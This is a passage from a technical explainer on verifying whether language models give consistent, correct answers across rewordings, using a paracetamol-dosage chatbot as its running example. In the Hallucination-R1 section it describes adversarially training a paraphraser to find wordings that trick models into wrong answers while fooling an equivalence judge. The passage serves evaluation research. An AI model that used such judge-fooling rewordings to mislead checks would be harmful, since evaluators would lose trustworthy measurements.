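Whether two answers agree depends on the question, so Hoche and colleagues include the question in their encoder's input. The answers "4,000 mg, taken 1,000 mg at a time" and "4,000 mg, taken 500 mg at a time" agree on the daily limit but not on the single dose.

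If a question has only a few possible answers, the verifier can compare those and ignore everything else in the text. *Vernier* (Yu, 2026) does this for questions about cause and effect. One question asks whether an alarm is less likely to ring than to stay silent, given how often a husband sets it. A second version replaces "husband" and "alarm" with placeholders such as X₂ and X₃ but keeps the numbers and the right answer. Yu compares only the probabilities of the possible answers, here "yes" and "no", across the two versions. Comparing the whole vocabulary would penalise a model for harmlessly repeating "husband" in one version and "X₂" in the other.

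Similar probabilities don't always produce the same answer, though. If the most likely answer leads the second by γ, the total variation distance between the two versions' answer distributions must reach at least γ/2 before the order can change. If "yes" has a probability of 0.95 and "no" 0.05, the probabilities can shift by up to 0.45 without reversing the answer. At 0.55 and 0.45, a shift of just over 0.05 reverses it. A relational property with a small η therefore guarantees the same most likely answer only if that answer also has a clear lead.

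### Long answers need separate claims

The answer to a question like "What should I know before taking paracetamol?" might make twenty claims. Answers to two wordings of this question could both be entirely true but include different facts, so an equivalence test on the whole text would classify them as inconsistent. A single verdict of "incorrect" also wouldn't show whether one claim was false or all twenty were.

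The alternative is to split the answer into claims and check each one. The specification then needs a list of claims that every answer must include, because otherwise an answer that makes no claims would pass. It also needs a rule for claims that aren't on the list. AMEGA, a medical test with 135 open-ended questions, has 1,337 such criteria, about ten per question. A judge scores each answer against them, and the weighted results add up to a maximum of 50 points per patient case. This scoring is reasonable for comparing models, but a total of 45 doesn't show whether the model lost five points for a minor detail or a dangerous omission.

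Guarantees for single claims weaken quickly when a user relies on all of them. If each of twenty claims is true with probability 0.99, and the errors are independent, then all twenty are true with probability

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If the errors may be dependent, the probability that the whole answer is correct could be anywhere from 0.80, if no two errors occur in the same answer, to 0.99, if the errors always occur together. To guarantee 0.99 for the whole answer under any dependence, the developer needs a probability of 0.9995 for each claim.

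Confidence also falls when the twenty guarantees are combined. If they come from sampling, each needs 99.75% confidence to give 95% confidence in all of them together.

### How much does rewording change factual answers?

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested language models on ParaRel, a collection of facts written as fill-in-the-blank statements, with several wordings for each fact. The models often gave different answers when the wording changed.

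*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 recent models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. The test items were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 1,000 questions from SQuAD, whose answers are in a supplied passage, and the open-ended questions from AMEGA. Llama 3.3 70B produced two new versions of each item. For the lexical version, it replaced words with synonyms. For the syntactic version, a grammar parser identified possible structural changes, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, and Llama then made one of them. The models answered at temperature 0. The table shows the average drops in score.

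| Test | Synonyms | Changed sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, percentage points) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the reference, percentage points) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

The models' ranking hardly changed on MMLU, where at most about three of the 253 pairs of models swapped places. On AMEGA, changing the words swapped about 14 pairs, and changing the structure swapped 16. Replacing words in SQuAD with synonyms moved GPT-4.1 Nano from 8th to 12th place.

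The large drop on MMLU probably makes the models look more fragile than they are. Kostić and colleagues print an example question about Maslow's theory of motivation, where the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The lexical version changes this option to "Ladder of necessities", which is not a name for the theory. Llama was instructed to keep technical terms but evidently didn't always do so. A model that gets such a question wrong may have done so because the paraphrase made the question faulty.

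Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, which Kostić and colleagues take as evidence that size doesn't guarantee robustness. The difference may partly be due to the smallest models' low starting accuracy, since the smallest one answered only 13.3% of the original questions correctly. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less.

These results are changes in averages, whereas Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for the worst wording in *Hallucination-R1*. They trained a small model to paraphrase questions, rewarding it only when a judge, DeepSeek-V3, accepted the rewording as equivalent and the model under test then answered wrongly. They trained it against one small model, but its rewordings also caused errors in others. GPT-5 answered 5,437 questions from the SimpleQuestions dataset correctly in their original wording. With one rewording per question, it failed on 9.9% of these,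 and with five, it failed at least once on 26.0%. If the five results had been independent, the second figure would have been about 41%, so the failures must cluster on particular questions. For Qwen2.5 32B, the figures were 34.6% and 71.2%.

Some of these failures may be judging errors. The paraphraser is rewarded for whatever the judge, DeepSeek-V3, accepts, so it may have learned to change the meaning in ways the judge misses. Mathematics allows a stricter check, because a proof can refute a false paraphrase of a theorem. *FormInv* (2026) used the proof checker Lean to refute a generated paraphrase which stated that a number divides a sum exactly when it divides each part. (The number 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1.) On average, individual language models rejected about 87.5% of eleven paraphrases already known to be bad.

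Yu, Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on their rewordings and tested it on SimpleQuestions, with up to eight rewordings per question, this time written by DeepSeek-V3. The model became more consistent without learning more facts. The share of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 5.7% to 18.3%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 42.0% to 36.0%.

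### Questions and answers from a knowledge graph

So far, someone has had to write the output set for each question by hand. *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) describes a certifier that avoids this by generating questions and accepted answers from the same knowledge graph. Each entity in the graph has a list of names and a short descriptive text, and each relation, such as "treats", may also have several names. Lumos can also express this certifier.

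A program picks a random path through the graph and fills in a question template, such as "Which drug treats disease B but is contraindicated for disease A?" It chooses at random among each entity's and relation's names, so the wording varies. The answer is the entity at the end of the path, and the output set contains all of its names. This solves the specification problem within the graph, because the graph already lists which names mean the same thing.

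The prompt also contains the descriptive texts needed to find the answer, so the test measures comprehension rather than memory. In a harder version, the program shuffles these texts and adds a distractor, a text about an entity with the right relation that isn't on the path. For each specification, the researchers sampled 250 prompts and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a correct answer. They used 50 specifications from Wikidata5m, a general graph, and nine from PrimeKG, a medical one. The table gives the average lower and upper limits for some of the models, which all date from 2024.

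| Model | General | General, with distractors | Medical | Medical, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–89% | 64–75% | 97–100% | 92–98% |
| GPT-4o | 80–89% | 62–74% | 97–100% | 85–95% |
| Phi-3 14B | 54–66% | 33–45% | 93–98% | 75–85% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30–41% | 22–33% | 43–56% | 39–52% |

The experiments are narrower than the specification. To make grading easy, each prompt was multiple choice, and a program looked for the right option in the reply. The certificates therefore don't cover free text, where a model might use a name that the graph lacks or add a false remark. They also apply to a distribution of prompts as a whole, so a model with a good certificate could still fail every time on one of a drug's names.

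With a small change, the program could test consistency. It would draw a path, write five wordings of the question and count a success only if all five answers were correct. With no failures in 300 draws, the developer would have 95% confidence that at least 98.8% of the groups of wordings pass.

Later work has mostly extended the method. The version published in 2026, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, keeps the same approach. *Towards Trustworthy Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2024) applies conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers that includes the right one with a chosen probability. A set of answers is more useful to a doctor who can consider three candidates than to a patient who needs one number.

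*KGQuiz* (2023) warns that many knowledge graphs contain errors and outdated facts. A certificate based on such a graph would count a correct answer as wrong wherever it contradicted the graph. Questions that a language model writes from a graph also need checking. *GraphCert* (2026) ran automatic checks on such questions before using them for training, and rejected 36% of those about healthcare and 35% of those about literature. These checks don't certify the behaviour of the model that answers the questions.

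### A specification for the paracetamol question

The developer of the chatbot could write the following.

1. The system is a fixed model with a fixed system prompt, and it always returns the most likely answer. The first line must contain either an amount with its unit or "I don't know", and nothing else.
2. The prompt set contains 500 wordings. People have checked that each one asks about a healthy adult and a period of 24 hours. Wordings that call the drug "acetaminophen" belong in the set, but questions about children or people with liver disease do not.
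3. The reference is 4,000 mg, from a named leaflet with its date. An amount is correct if it converts to exactly 4,000 mg.
4. No answer may give a wrong amount, and at most 2% of the answers may be "I don't know".
5. After the first line, the answer may make only claims from a list that a pharmacist has approved, in any wording.

A program can check the first line of all 500 answers today, without a judge. If they all pass, the developer has a worst-case guarantee for the listed wordings, and every wording that gets an amount gets the same amount. If the chatbot samples its answers instead, a tool like BEAVER could bound the probability of a correct first line for each wording. This should be fairly easy because a short line in a fixed format leaves few alternatives, as with the email addresses on which BEAVER did best.

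The last condition must be checked by people or by an entailment test whose errors the developer has measured. The condition also rejects true claims the pharmacist didn't think of. Allowing any true claim would be fairer, but would require an oracle that can judge any statement a chatbot might make about medicine.

The developer can get only a distributional guarantee for wordings outside the 500, as with the passport request. The GPT-5 results suggest that someone looking for a bad wording may need only a few attempts.
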